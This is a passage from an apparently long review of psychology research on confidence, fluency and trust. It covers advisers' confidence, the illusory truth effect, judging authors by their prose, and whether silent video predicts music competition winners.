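Only the differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. Without feedback, people adopted the confident adviser's estimates almost completely, whether they were right or wrong. Their credibility ratings differed less, at 3.54 for the confident adviser and 3.20 for the unsure one. If Sah and colleagues had only asked people to rate their advisers, they would have greatly underestimated the effect of confidence.

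When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of people with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident adviser. People also followed the confident adviser further, so they had more to lose if that adviser was wrong, although checking less is understandable if you assume that confidence is a sign of accuracy. Confidence therefore protected bad advisers by making their advice more persuasive and less likely to be checked.

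People who never bought feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and unsure advice 0.42. Among those who bought it at least once, the weights were almost the same (0.67 and 0.68). This fits the idea that checking stops people from relying on confidence, but people chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Whether people punish overconfidence may also depend on how extreme it is. Students in Price and Stone's study still preferred the overconfident adviser even with feedback, but that adviser's probabilities were only about 15 percentage points too extreme. In Sah and colleagues' study, the confident but inaccurate adviser was about 95% sure and never right.

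Stanciu and Fiser looked at milder cases. In their example, two classmates, Anna and Emma, both scored 70% on their last maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. Correcting each for her past error gives Anna about 60% and Emma about 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

Their 60 participants watched two fictional advisers make 120 decisions, with the right answer shown each time and regular summaries of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They then bet on questions where the advisers disagreed. In the main test the advisers were equally accurate, but one was better calibrated. Participants didn't correct the advisers' stated confidence in the way recommended in the Anna and Emma example. They did notice calibration to some extent, since the more confident adviser had more influence only when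 also better calibrated. It seems people can spot a bluffer but are poor at judging how much to discount a moderately overconfident adviser's claims.

### Overconfidence that people forgive

Overconfident people don't always lose status when they are wrong. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012), in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, found that overconfident people gained higher status in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. The other members might not have known how good these people really were. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore tested this in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013) by showing people the overconfident members' actual performance, and the overconfident members still kept the status they had gained.

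The witness experiments measured something different, so this finding does not necessarily contradict them. A juror deciding whether to believe a statement has a direct reason to care whether the witness's last confident statement was true. Group members deciding whom to respect may also care about energy, sociability or willingness to take charge, which someone can have without being good at the task.

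How a person expresses confidence also matters. In *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (2019), Tenney and colleagues compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner. Participants assessed possible advisers or collaborators, then learned how well they had performed. Both forms of overconfidence were an advantage at first. Once the results were known, participants thought less of people who had made overconfident statements than of cautious people. But they still preferred people who had shown overconfidence only through their manner to cautious people, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out to be false.

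Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If a consultant says "I'm certain sales will double by June", the client can check in June. If the consultant only sits back, speaks firmly and holds the client's gaze, the client has no specific statement to hold against them. Bluffers may therefore not be found out, because a confident manner can impress people as much as a confident claim does, with less risk to the bluffer.

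### Judges who never learn the answers

Without feedback, a judge can still compare an adviser's answers with their own, but agreement is only a weak sign of accuracy. In the earlier example, a judge who was right 70% of the time agreed with an 80% accurate adviser only 8 percentage points more often than with a 60% accurate one.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people improve on this by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure. If a judge is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser has only a 20% chance of being right. If the judge is only 55% sure, the adviser's chance is 45%, so the disagreement is only a weak reason to trust the adviser less.

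Suppose the 70% judge is right on 90% of the questions where they feel sure, which make up half of the total, and on 50% of the rest. If the judge's and advisers' errors are independent, the gap between how often the judge agrees with a better adviser and with a worse one is:

gap in agreement = (2 × judge's accuracy − 1) × (better adviser's accuracy − worse adviser's accuracy)

On the questions where the judge feels sure, the gap is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percentage points, which is twice the overall gap. On the other questions it is zero. A judge who concentrates on the questions they feel sure about will therefore learn faster which adviser is better.

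By the same formula, a judge who is mostly wrong when sure is worse off than one who can only guess. If only 40% of the judge's sure answers are right, as might happen with a common misconception, the gap is −4 points, so the judge will agree more often with the worse adviser and come to trust that adviser more.

Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, in which volunteers compared boxes of dots, showed that the method can work. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. All four sounded sure equally often. Even without feedback, both the more accurate and the better calibrated advisers had more influence on the volunteers' decisions. The volunteers' answers to direct questions about trust showed a similar pattern but were less conclusive,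 and the group without feedback had only 23 people.

In a second experiment, the advisers' errors were no longer independent of the volunteers'. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with about 79% of a volunteer's right answers and 83% of their wrong ones. A volunteer who was right 70% of the time should have become slightly less sure when this adviser agreed, since the chance of being right fell from 70% to 69%. But volunteers without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and their ratings didn't reflect accuracy at all. Accurate advisers still had somewhat more influence on their decisions. Feedback made people trust accurate advisers more, but they still gave extra credit for agreement.

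In the third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and equally likely to agree with the volunteer overall. One adviser agreed more often when the volunteer was right and sure, and a second when the volunteer was right but unsure. Agreement is more useful to someone who is unsure, and volunteers who got feedback gave the second adviser the highest trust ratings. Volunteers who got no feedback gave the highest ratings to the first adviser, who agreed with what they were already sure of. This fits Pescetelli and Yeung's proposal, although the first adviser's lead over the second was not statistically significant.

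Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated networks of people who learned to trust each other in this way. When the simulated people made independent errors, they mostly came to trust the more accurate ones, but those who performed poorly had trouble telling good advisers from bad. In another simulation, two equally accurate groups leaned towards opposite answers. When the evidence was weak and feedback was rare, members of each group came to trust their own group more than the other. This preference shrank as feedback became more frequent.

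## Do statements that are easy to read seem truer, and their authors more able?

The ease of reading a sentence can sway a judgement, as an adviser's confidence can. Suppose someone reads that "the gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" and meets the same sentence again a week later. The second reading is slightly faster and feels easier. The reader notices the feeling but not its cause. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. So the reader attributes the ease to the sentence itself, takes it as a sign of truth, and rates the sentence as truer than they otherwise would.

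This is the usual explanation, and it implies that the effect should sometimes fail. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) point out in *The Trajectory of Truth* that readers can discount the feeling of ease if they realise it comes only from having seen the sentence ten minutes ago. The last step also depends on the reader having learned to associate ease with truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, cite research in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood instead, and the effect of repetition reversed.

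### Why ease is often a fair guide

Most factual questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose 60% of the people who mention the capital of Australia say Canberra, and the other 40% split evenly between four other cities. A listener has heard one such remark and has kept only a vague sense of having met it before. A quiz then shows a statement that is equally likely to be the true one or one particular false one, and it seems familiar:

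odds that it is true = 60% / 10% = 6 to 1

Trusting the familiar statement can work even if most people are wrong, as long as they give the true answer more often than any particular false one. If only 30% said that Australia's capital was Canberra and the rest were spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, each wrong answer would come from 5% of people. The odds would then favor Canberra over any one of them by 6 to 1, and a listener who trusted the familiar statement would be right about 86% of the time.

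Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, give a reason to expect repeated statements to seem truer. Communication depends on speakers mostly trying to tell the truth, so having heard something before is a reasonable cue that it is true.

The cue gets weaker when people share the same mistake. If all 40% said Sydney, the odds would fall to 1.5 to 1. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a survey in which nearly half of British and Dutch teachers believed that people use only ten percent of their brains. An advertiser can also repeat a false claim until it is the version people have seen or heard most often. The argument does not cover ease of reading that comes from good prose, which a chatbot, for example, can produce whether or not the content is right.

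### What repetition does

Hasher and colleagues first reported the effect of repetition in 1977. In three sessions, they asked people to judge plausible statements. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". Half of the statements in the later sessions were repeats. People rated the repeated statements as truer in each session than in the one before, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

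Most later experiments have two phases. Participants first see a set of statements and typically do something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. After a delay, they judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. The experimenters usually rotate the statements so that each one is old for some participants and new for others. Any average difference in judged truth between old and new statements must then come from repetition, which here is unrelated to whether a statement is true.

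Ye and colleagues pooled 182 of these studies, with 31,184 participants, and estimated that repeated statements were rated 0.37 standard deviations higher than new ones on average. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

Ye and colleagues had already lowered that figure because small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which often means that researchers have left disappointing results unpublished. They also had to fill in missing statistics for many results, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they assumed. They had some concerns about bias in 139 of the 182 studies, mainly because researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but the effects in those studies didn't differ significantly from those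 in the rest. So there is little doubt that the effect exists, although it is small.

What happens when people first meet a statement makes a large difference. The upper and lower halves of this table divide the same body of research in two different ways:

| At the first encounter, participants ... | Average effect |
|---|---|
| judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 |
| did an unrelated task | 0.42 |
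| only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| received a sign that it was false | −0.18 |
| received no sign either way | 0.43 |
| received a sign that it was true | 0.70 |

People who had to judge a statement's truth straight away showed almost no effect later. The question may have prompted them to use what they knew, or some may have remembered and repeated their first answer. The protection seems to last only about two days.

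When participants had a sign that a statement was false, repetition on average made them believe it less. The kind of sign seems to matter. Telling people after the first phase which statements were false had a very strong effect (−1.12), while labels, such as a note that fact-checkers disputed the claim, had no reliable effect (0.04). Both figures are based on only a few results. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

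Most of this research used trivia or similar plain statements, for which the average effect was 0.41. For news headlines it was only 0.17. Researchers usually choose trivia that participants can't judge, whereas many headlines give readers some basis for judging them. The figure for trivia therefore probably overstates how much one repetition makes an ordinary news story seem true.

Ye and colleagues found no clear difference between short and long delays, but their comparisons were mostly between different experiments with different materials. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at four delays and analysed the answers of 567. When the test followed immediately, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. The difference fell to 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month, when it was still detectable.

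Advertisers and politicians repeat themselves far more than once. In Hassan and Barber's second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements up to 27 times in a session that lasted over an hour. A week later they rated the statements on a six-point scale:

| Times shown before | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

A single showing produced half of the total gain. Hassan and Barber describe the growth as logarithmic and suggest that, in theory, belief would keep rising indefinitely by ever smaller amounts. A logarithmic curve does fit better than a straight line, but the ratings flatten out sooner than it predicts and seem to approach a limit. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of the count adds the same amount. Hassan and Barber added 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm, so the first showing is one doubling (from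 1 to 2), and it added 0.62 points. The next 26 showings make nearly four doublings (from 2 to 28), but together they added only 0.61 points.

Repetition can also work against a speaker when its purpose is obvious. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback that used a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared up to seven times in the interview. According to Koch and Zerback's statistical model, repetition in itself made the claim more believable, but readers also saw it as an attempt to persuade them, so they trusted both the founder and the claim less.

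### Does knowing the answer protect people?

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made statements seem truer, both obscure ones and ones that most people could be expected to know were true or false. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition affects only people who don't know the answer. On that assumption, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean would never believe that the Atlantic is, however often they read it.

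This doesn't yet show that people disregard what they know, because some people don't know a "known" fact, and they could produce the whole effect. Fazio and colleagues therefore used multinomial processing tree models, which turn assumptions about how people reach an answer into predicted percentages of "true" and "false" answers. Their models used three probabilities. *K* is the chance that a person finds the answer in memory, *F* is the chance that they go by ease and say "true", and *G* is the chance that they say "true" when guessing.

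In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, ease decides some answers before knowledge comes into play, and people use what they know only for the rest. The chance that someone calls a false statement true is then:

knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

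Suppose people know 60% of the answers and guess "true" half the time, and that *F* is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. The models then predict:

| Share of "true" answers | New | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| False statements | 20% | 24% | 36% |

The predictions differ only for false statements. If knowledge comes first, repetition makes people more likely to say "true" when they don't know, but no worse at telling true from false, so the gap between the rows stays at 60 percentage points. If fluency comes first, the gap shrinks to 48 points because people answer "true" to some false statements they could have rejected.

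Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not. In *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) reanalysed one of the experiments, in which 39 people had judged 176 statements. They calculated that the answers were more than 10⁴² times as probable under the fluency-first model as under the knowledge-first model. This ratio compares only the two models as their designers wrote them, and it can be enormous even if neither is right.

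Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, found fault with the knowledge-first model's assumption that people know as much about the false statements as about the true ones. A false statement can be harder or easier to judge than its true counterpart, depending on the wrong answer it gives. For example, it is easier to see that the Mediterranean isn't the largest ocean than that the Atlantic isn't. When they dropped the assumption, the model fitted the 2015 data well, with people's knowledge estimated at 68% for the well-known true statements and only 26% for the well-known false ones.

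This matters because people who know fewer of the false statements than of the true ones have to guess at more of the false ones. If repetition makes them guess "true" more often, it will add more mistakes on false statements than correct answers on true ones. The gap between how often they call true and false statements "true" will then shrink, as the fluency-first model predicts, even though nobody has ignored what they knew.

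Schmidt and Heck then ran three online experiments, with 170 to 240 people each. To shift the guessing, they told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. The last experiment shifted the guessing most. Among its participants who believed that 75% of the statements were true, repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 29% to 44% for well-known falsehoods, but only from 81% to 87% for well-known truths. The fluency-first model fitted these data better than either version of the knowledge-first model. The other two experiments gave less clear results, and Schmidt and Heck conclude that they can't yet reject the revised knowledge-first model.

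They also found a problem with *F*, which is supposed to measure reliance on ease. In the fluency-first model, it was 0.08 for people who believed that a quarter of the statements were true and 0.26 for those who believed that three quarters were. Being told the proportion can't have made the sentences easier to read. Perhaps people trust a feeling of ease more when they expect statements to be true, which would be sensible, or perhaps *F* measures something else, such as recognition.

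*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. A reanalysis of older data with revised models did not clearly favour either account, so the researchers collected answers from 324 more people. One new experiment included statements so implausible that almost anyone would know they were false. Repetition should raise belief in these about as much as in other falsehoods if people rely on fluency first, but should hardly raise it if they consult their knowledge first. The new data strongly favoured the account in which knowledge comes first.

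The order of the two processes therefore remains unsettled. Even under the knowledge-first model, repetition should lead some people to accept falsehoods that most can recognise, because there are always some who don't know the answer or fail to recall it. So a lawyer can't assume that a false claim is harmless just because it contradicts common knowledge.

Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who are inclined to disagree with it. Jiang and colleagues showed claims about climate change to people who accepted climate science. On a six-point scale, these people rated sceptical claims about half a point truer if they had seen them once before (0.48 points in one experiment and 0.63 in another). They still rated repeated sceptical claims lower than new claims that agreed with climate science, so a claim's content affected their ratings more than repetition did.

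### Is it really the ease?

Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, and it may also strengthen the links in memory between the things the sentence mentions. Some psychologists think these links explain why repeated sentences seem true. Experiments on contradictions suggest that ease can't be the whole explanation. Mikell and Powell describe one by Unkelbach and Rom, in which people read a statement and later judged another that contradicted it. People judged the contradictions faster than completely new statements, which suggests that the contradictions were easier to process, but rated them as less true.

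Mikell and Powell looked for the same kind of influence over a longer chain of reasoning. Some participants read that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. Later they judged whether the space shuttle Columbia had disintegrated over Texas in 2003. It had, and the crew died, but it takes several steps of reasoning to see that the statements conflict. In three experiments with 1,020 people, reading a statement affected how true people found other statements that it implied or conflicted with. People seem to have partly believed what they had read.

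Reber and Schwarz ran a cleaner test of ease, without repetition, in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to accept the easy-to-read ones as true. But the effect size was only 0.13, about a quarter of the usual estimate for repetition at the time, and later results have been mixed.

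In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to reproduce a related finding in two online experiments. In theory, people respond to ease of reading mainly when it surprises them, for instance when a high-contrast sentence follows several low-contrast ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier. Yet neither the contrast nor unexpected changes in it affected how true the statements seemed. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

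Their result suggests that people don't treat every kind of ease as a sign of truth. Vogel, Silva and colleagues, in *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye*, cite research in which judgements of truth depended more on how easily people grasped the meaning than on how easily they could see the words. The pooled results on repetition also support this. Repeating a statement in different words made it seem true at least as effectively as repeating it exactly, although few experiments tested rewording.

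*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast* (2015) reports experiments that taught participants to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. Participants were harder to retrain when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. This makes sense if people learn from experience to associate ease with truth, because they hear the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, while the colour of print has no comparable link to truth.

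Rhyme also makes a statement easier to process. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), asked people how accurately unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. People thought "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" was more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The difference shrank when the experimenters told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, as we would expect if they had been mistaking the pleasure of the rhyme for truth.

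But rhyme changes more than how easy a sentence is to read. A rhyming sentence sounds like a proverb, and people may assume that a proverb has survived because generations found it accurate. That would be a separate and not unreasonable reason to believe it. There is strong evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer, but much weaker evidence that other sources of ease do. A clear, dark typeface may not make a page any more credible.

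### Judging the author by the prose

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer reported that most of the undergraduates he surveyed admitted to choosing more complex words to seem intelligent. To test whether this worked, he took personal statements written for graduate school applications and replaced words with the longest alternatives in a thesaurus. Readers thought less of applicants whose statements he had made more complex.

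A thesaurus often suggests words that don't quite fit, so these readers may have been reacting to bad writing, which is a fair reason to mark an applicant down. Oppenheimer's next experiments largely avoided this problem. In one, people read either a simpler or a more complex published translation of the same passage by Descartes. In another, he replaced the long words in a dissertation summary with shorter ones. In both, readers of the simpler text thought the author was more intelligent.

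He also printed a text in a hard-to-read font, without changing the words, and readers again thought less of the author. But when the text was faint, apparently because the printer was low on toner, readers judged the author more favourably than readers of a clear copy did. They could see why the text was hard to read and seem to have overcorrected. This fits the idea that ease of reading misleads people only while they mistake its source. The experiments were fairly small, though, and the font result calls for some caution now that colour contrast, a very similar manipulation, has failed to affect judgements of truth.

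An accent can make speech harder to follow, and jurors may have to assess a witness whose first language isn't theirs. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) played listeners recordings of trivia such as "Ants don't sleep". The listeners knew the speakers were only reading sentences the experimenters had supplied, so the speakers' knowledge and honesty were irrelevant. Even so, the listeners rated the statements as less true when the speaker had a foreign accent. In a second experiment, listeners who knew what the researchers were testing corrected for mild accents but not heavy ones.

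Other researchers have not reproduced this effect reliably. Souza and Markman did not find it in *Foreign Accent Does Not Influence Cognitive Judgments* (2013), and neither did Stocker (2017) among listeners in Switzerland. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) did find it, and they reported that it weakened after listeners had some practice with the accent, as the explanation based on ease predicts. These results are too mixed to say with confidence that the effort of understanding an accent makes a statement seem less true. The experiments also do not measure prejudice against foreign witnesses, which could harm a witness's credibility even if every word were easy to follow.

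Difficulty sometimes impresses people, as the eminent professor's jargon did in the mock trial about PCBs. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to judge the quality of the research. He added to one of the abstracts a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in its new setting. Readers tended to rate whichever abstract had the equation more highly.

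A simple fluency account predicts the reverse, because the equation made the abstract harder to understand. The readers probably used a different cue. They may have assumed that research with mathematics in it takes more skill, and many of them couldn't tell that this equation was meaningless. Oppenheimer's readers could judge more easily, since anyone can see that a personal statement doesn't need such long words. Difficulty may therefore help an author when readers think the subject requires it, and hurt when they can see that it doesn't. This fits Eriksson's finding that the equation did not impress readers with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

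## Can people pick music competition winners better from silent video?

In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay found that people were better at picking the winners of music competitions from silent video than from recordings with sound. Psychologists call this the sight-over-sound effect. It held for professional musicians as well as novices, although most professionals say that sound matters most when they judge a performance. The musicians were thus misled in their own field, unlike the readers who had studied mathematics or science and were not impressed by Eriksson's meaningless equation.

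Tsay's experiments had 1,164 participants, according to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Silent line videos pick music contest winners*. Most of them saw or heard six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions, mainly for piano, and tried to pick each winner. Random guesses would be right 33.3% of the time.

In the first experiment, participants chose which type of recording they would rather use to win a cash bonus. Most (58.5%) chose sound alone, 14.2% chose silent video, and 27.4% chose video with sound, even though that last option reduced the bonus.

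Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026), in *When eyes outvote ears*, give the success rates from the next four experiments:

| Participants | Sound only | Video with sound | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 novices | 25.5% | – | 52.5% |
| 185 novices | 28.8% | 35.4% | 46.4% |
| 35 professional musicians | 20.5% | – | 46.6% |
| 103 professional musicians | 25.7% | 29.5% | 47.0% |

In the experiments with 106 and 35 people, everyone judged both types of clip. In the other two, each person judged only one type. With silent video, people clearly beat chance. With sound alone they did worse than chance, and with video and sound together they did no better than chance.

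The professionals' training did not help them. Professionals who watched silent video felt very unsure of their answers, but they were right more often than those who could hear the music. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which kind of recording to rely on.

Tsay also reported that she found the same pattern with clips of one and three seconds, and that people who could hear the music still performed at chance with clips of up to a minute. In *Sound Judgment*, Scannell (2014) objects that she gave no data for these tests and did not say how well people did with a minute of silent video.

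### What could viewers see in six seconds?

Tsay's sixth experiment reduced the silent clips to moving outlines, which hide the players' faces and most of their clothing. The 89 participants still picked the winner 48.8% of the time. The review *Ancillary body movements in piano performance* (2026) takes this as a sign that movement matters more than looks or dress. But the outlines also preserve camera movement and how much of the player is in the shot, so they don't completely isolate the player's own movement.

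In the seventh experiment, 262 people picked the finalist who best fitted each of six descriptions, without trying to pick the winner. Tsay then checked how often their choice had won:

| Description | How often the chosen player had won (silent video) |
|---|---|
| Most passionate | 59.6% |
| Most involved | 53.1% |
| Most motivated | 52.8% |
| Most creative | 44.6% |
| Most unique | 43.6% |
| Most confident | 37.4% |

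With sound alone, the rates ranged from 26.1% for creativity to 39.5% for confidence. Confidence was the only description for which silent video had no significant advantage. Looking confident, which helps advisers and witnesses so much, was therefore a weak guide to who had won. Juries seem to have favoured players who looked absorbed in the music over those who just looked confident.

### Ensembles and orchestras

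Tsay's *The vision heuristic* (2014) used six-second clips from eight competitions for ensembles such as string quartets. In the first experiment, with 118 novices, people picked the winning group 46.4% of the time from silent video, but did no better than chance when they could hear the music. In another experiment, 166 people watched only silent clips. Those who saw the whole group were right 47.8% of the time, those who saw only its leader 43.2%, and those who saw only another member 33.4%, the same as guessing.

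Professional musicians did less well with ensembles than with soloists. The 193 professionals in this research picked the winning ensemble 40.1% of the time from silent video of the whole group. When they saw only the leader, the rate was 35.8%, which was not significantly above chance.

Tsay also paired orchestras from the world's top ten with regional or university orchestras, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 172 participants identified the top orchestra 64.3% of the time from silent video, 60.6% from video with sound and 53.0% from sound alone. Pipa (2014), in *World-class orchestras judged by sight not sound*, reports that people could identify the best orchestras "accurately" from silent video. This overstates the result, since participants got more than a third of the pairs wrong. A famous orchestra may also play in a grander hall and have better camera work, and viewers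 could use either to identify it without judging how its members play.

### Different clips, different results

Scannell ran two early replications as an undergraduate. Both used five pairs of pianists, each with a winner and a less successful competitor. With 60-second clips, 112 students did no better than chance in any format. With six-second clips, 69 students beat chance only when they heard the music without video. Both experiments were small and changed several things at once.

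Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, then ran larger experiments. The first reused nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips. The second paired the winner with the runner-up instead of using sets of three, and used different clips of the same musicians, the same competitions or both. The third paired five winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds, to make the difference in skill easier to notice.

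| Experiment | Participants | Guessing | Sound only | Video with sound | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay's clips | 375 | 33.3% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Winner and runner-up | 300 | 50% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 51.1% |
| Winner and weaker player | 150 | 50% | 68.4% | 63.6% | 45.2% |

The first experiment reproduced Tsay's pattern, but people watching silent video beat chance by only 5 percentage points, compared with 13 among Tsay's 185 novices. In the second, people watching silent video did no better than chance. In the third, people did best when they could hear the music.

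Mehr and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears with modest changes to the method. Their second experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because beating chance by the same margin is harder with two players than with three. A standard model of such choices assumes that viewers form an impression of each player, with some random error, and pick the most impressive one. Under this model, a viewer who is right 38.7% of the time with three players would be right about 55% of the time with two. Mehr and colleagues' margin of error ran from 47.7% to 54.5%, so their result is only slightly lower than their first experiment would predict. It may also be harder to tell the winner from the runner-up than from the player who came third.

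Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023), in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality*, also object that Mehr and colleagues compared each format with chance but did not compare silent video directly with sound in the second experiment. When Chiba and colleagues did so, silent video was significantly better (*p* = 0.003). This is a fair point about the name of the effect, but the difference came from people doing badly with sound, and watching the silent clips would not have helped anyone pick the winner.

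Wilbiks and Yi (2022), in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, repeated the ensemble experiment with Tsay's own clips and 96 novices, a sample size chosen to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The novices picked the winner from silent video 35.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This is far below Tsay's 46.4% and within the margin of error of chance. Their abstract reports the same result for sound and for video with sound, but they tested only silent video.

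Wilbiks and Yi asked which group should win, while Tsay's participants tried to identify the group that had won. Viewers might answer these questions differently if they thought juries had different tastes from their own. This small difference seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, though, and the original ensemble result now looks doubtful.

### When the finalists are nearly equal

The third experiment by Mehr and colleagues suggests that silent video works best when the players are close in skill. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a jury gives each player a mark for sound and a mark for sight, and adds them to get the final score. Suppose too that the two marks are unrelated and count equally. The correlation between the score and the mark for sound is then:

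correlation with sound = √[variance of sound / (variance of sound + variance of sight)]

The variance measures how much the players differ. Finalists have all survived several rounds, so they may sound much alike while still differing in how they move. Let the variance be 1 for sound and 2 for sight. Then add weaker players, who raise the variance of sound to 9:

| Players | Variance of sound | Variance of sight | Correlation of score with sound | Correlation of score with sight |
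|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists only | 1 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| With weaker players | 9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The jury uses the same scoring rule in both rows. Sight predicts the scores better only because the finalists differ more in how they look than in how they sound. Even if the jury gave sound 1.3 times as much weight as sight, sight would still predict their scores better.

If the marks follow bell curves, these correlations mean that someone who knew only the marks for sight would pick the higher-scoring of two finalists 80% of the time, and someone who knew only the marks for sound 70% of the time. In the wider field, the rates would be 64% for sight and 86% for sound. The variances are invented, and weaker players might also look stiffer, which would make sight more useful in the wider field than in this example.

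Chiba and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, then tested this idea with 155 Japanese participants. They used competitions for piano and for the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese stringed folk instrument. Some pairs consisted of the winner and the runner-up, and others of the winner and a lower-ranked player. Each participant judged five pairs of each kind, both from silent video and from sound.

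The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen score from silent video was higher than a randomly chosen score from sound, with ties counting as half. A figure of 50% would mean that neither format had an advantage.

| Instrument | Winner against | Chance that silent video did better |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | Runner-up | 69% |
| Piano | Lower-ranked player | 48% |
| Shamisen | Runner-up | 51% |
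| Shamisen | Lower-ranked player | 40% |

For both piano and shamisen, silent video was less useful relative to sound when the gap in skill was larger, as the calculation predicts. But participants did clearly better with silent video only for closely matched pianists, and clearly better with sound only for shamisen players of very different rank. The lack of a clear advantage for sound when pianists differed more in skill is puzzling, because Chiba and colleagues used the same clips of winners and weaker pianists as Mehr and colleagues, whose American participants had done much better with sound.

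The gap in skill differed between the two instruments. Three of the five weaker pianists had come third or reached the semi-finals, while some of the weaker shamisen players had finished outside the top twenty. Shamisen clips also offered less to look at, because the players dressed casually, moved less and were filmed by a fixed camera. Blind musicians developed the style, and Chiba and colleagues suggest that this may have kept its players from emphasising visual display.

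Results from youth competitions fit the same explanation, since young players differ more from one another than top professionals do. According to Chiba and colleagues, two of Tsay's supplementary experiments used youth competitions and found almost no difference between silent video and sound. In one, people picked the winner 70% of the time from silent video and 69% from sound. In the other, the figures were 56% and 53%.

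### Controlling what the camera shows

Only some of Tsay's clips show the player's hands. Mehr and colleagues also noticed that some performers wore revealing outfits while their rivals dressed conservatively, and that the camera moved in only some clips. Someone choosing six seconds from a long performance could also unintentionally pick a more dramatic moment for the winner. Mehr and colleagues predicted that the effect would disappear with better-matched clips.

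Individual clips can mislead viewers. In one of Chiba and colleagues' piano pairs, people who saw silent video did worse than chance, perhaps because the winner made unusual faces while playing. In one shamisen pair, people did better with silent video than with sound, possibly because the lower-ranked player's instrument had a more striking tone. Both pairs included a man and a woman, and viewers may have been slightly inclined to assume that the man had won. Across 13 mixed-gender pairs, they picked the winner 64% of the time when it was a man and 56% when it was a woman, but this is weak evidence because only four of the winners were women.

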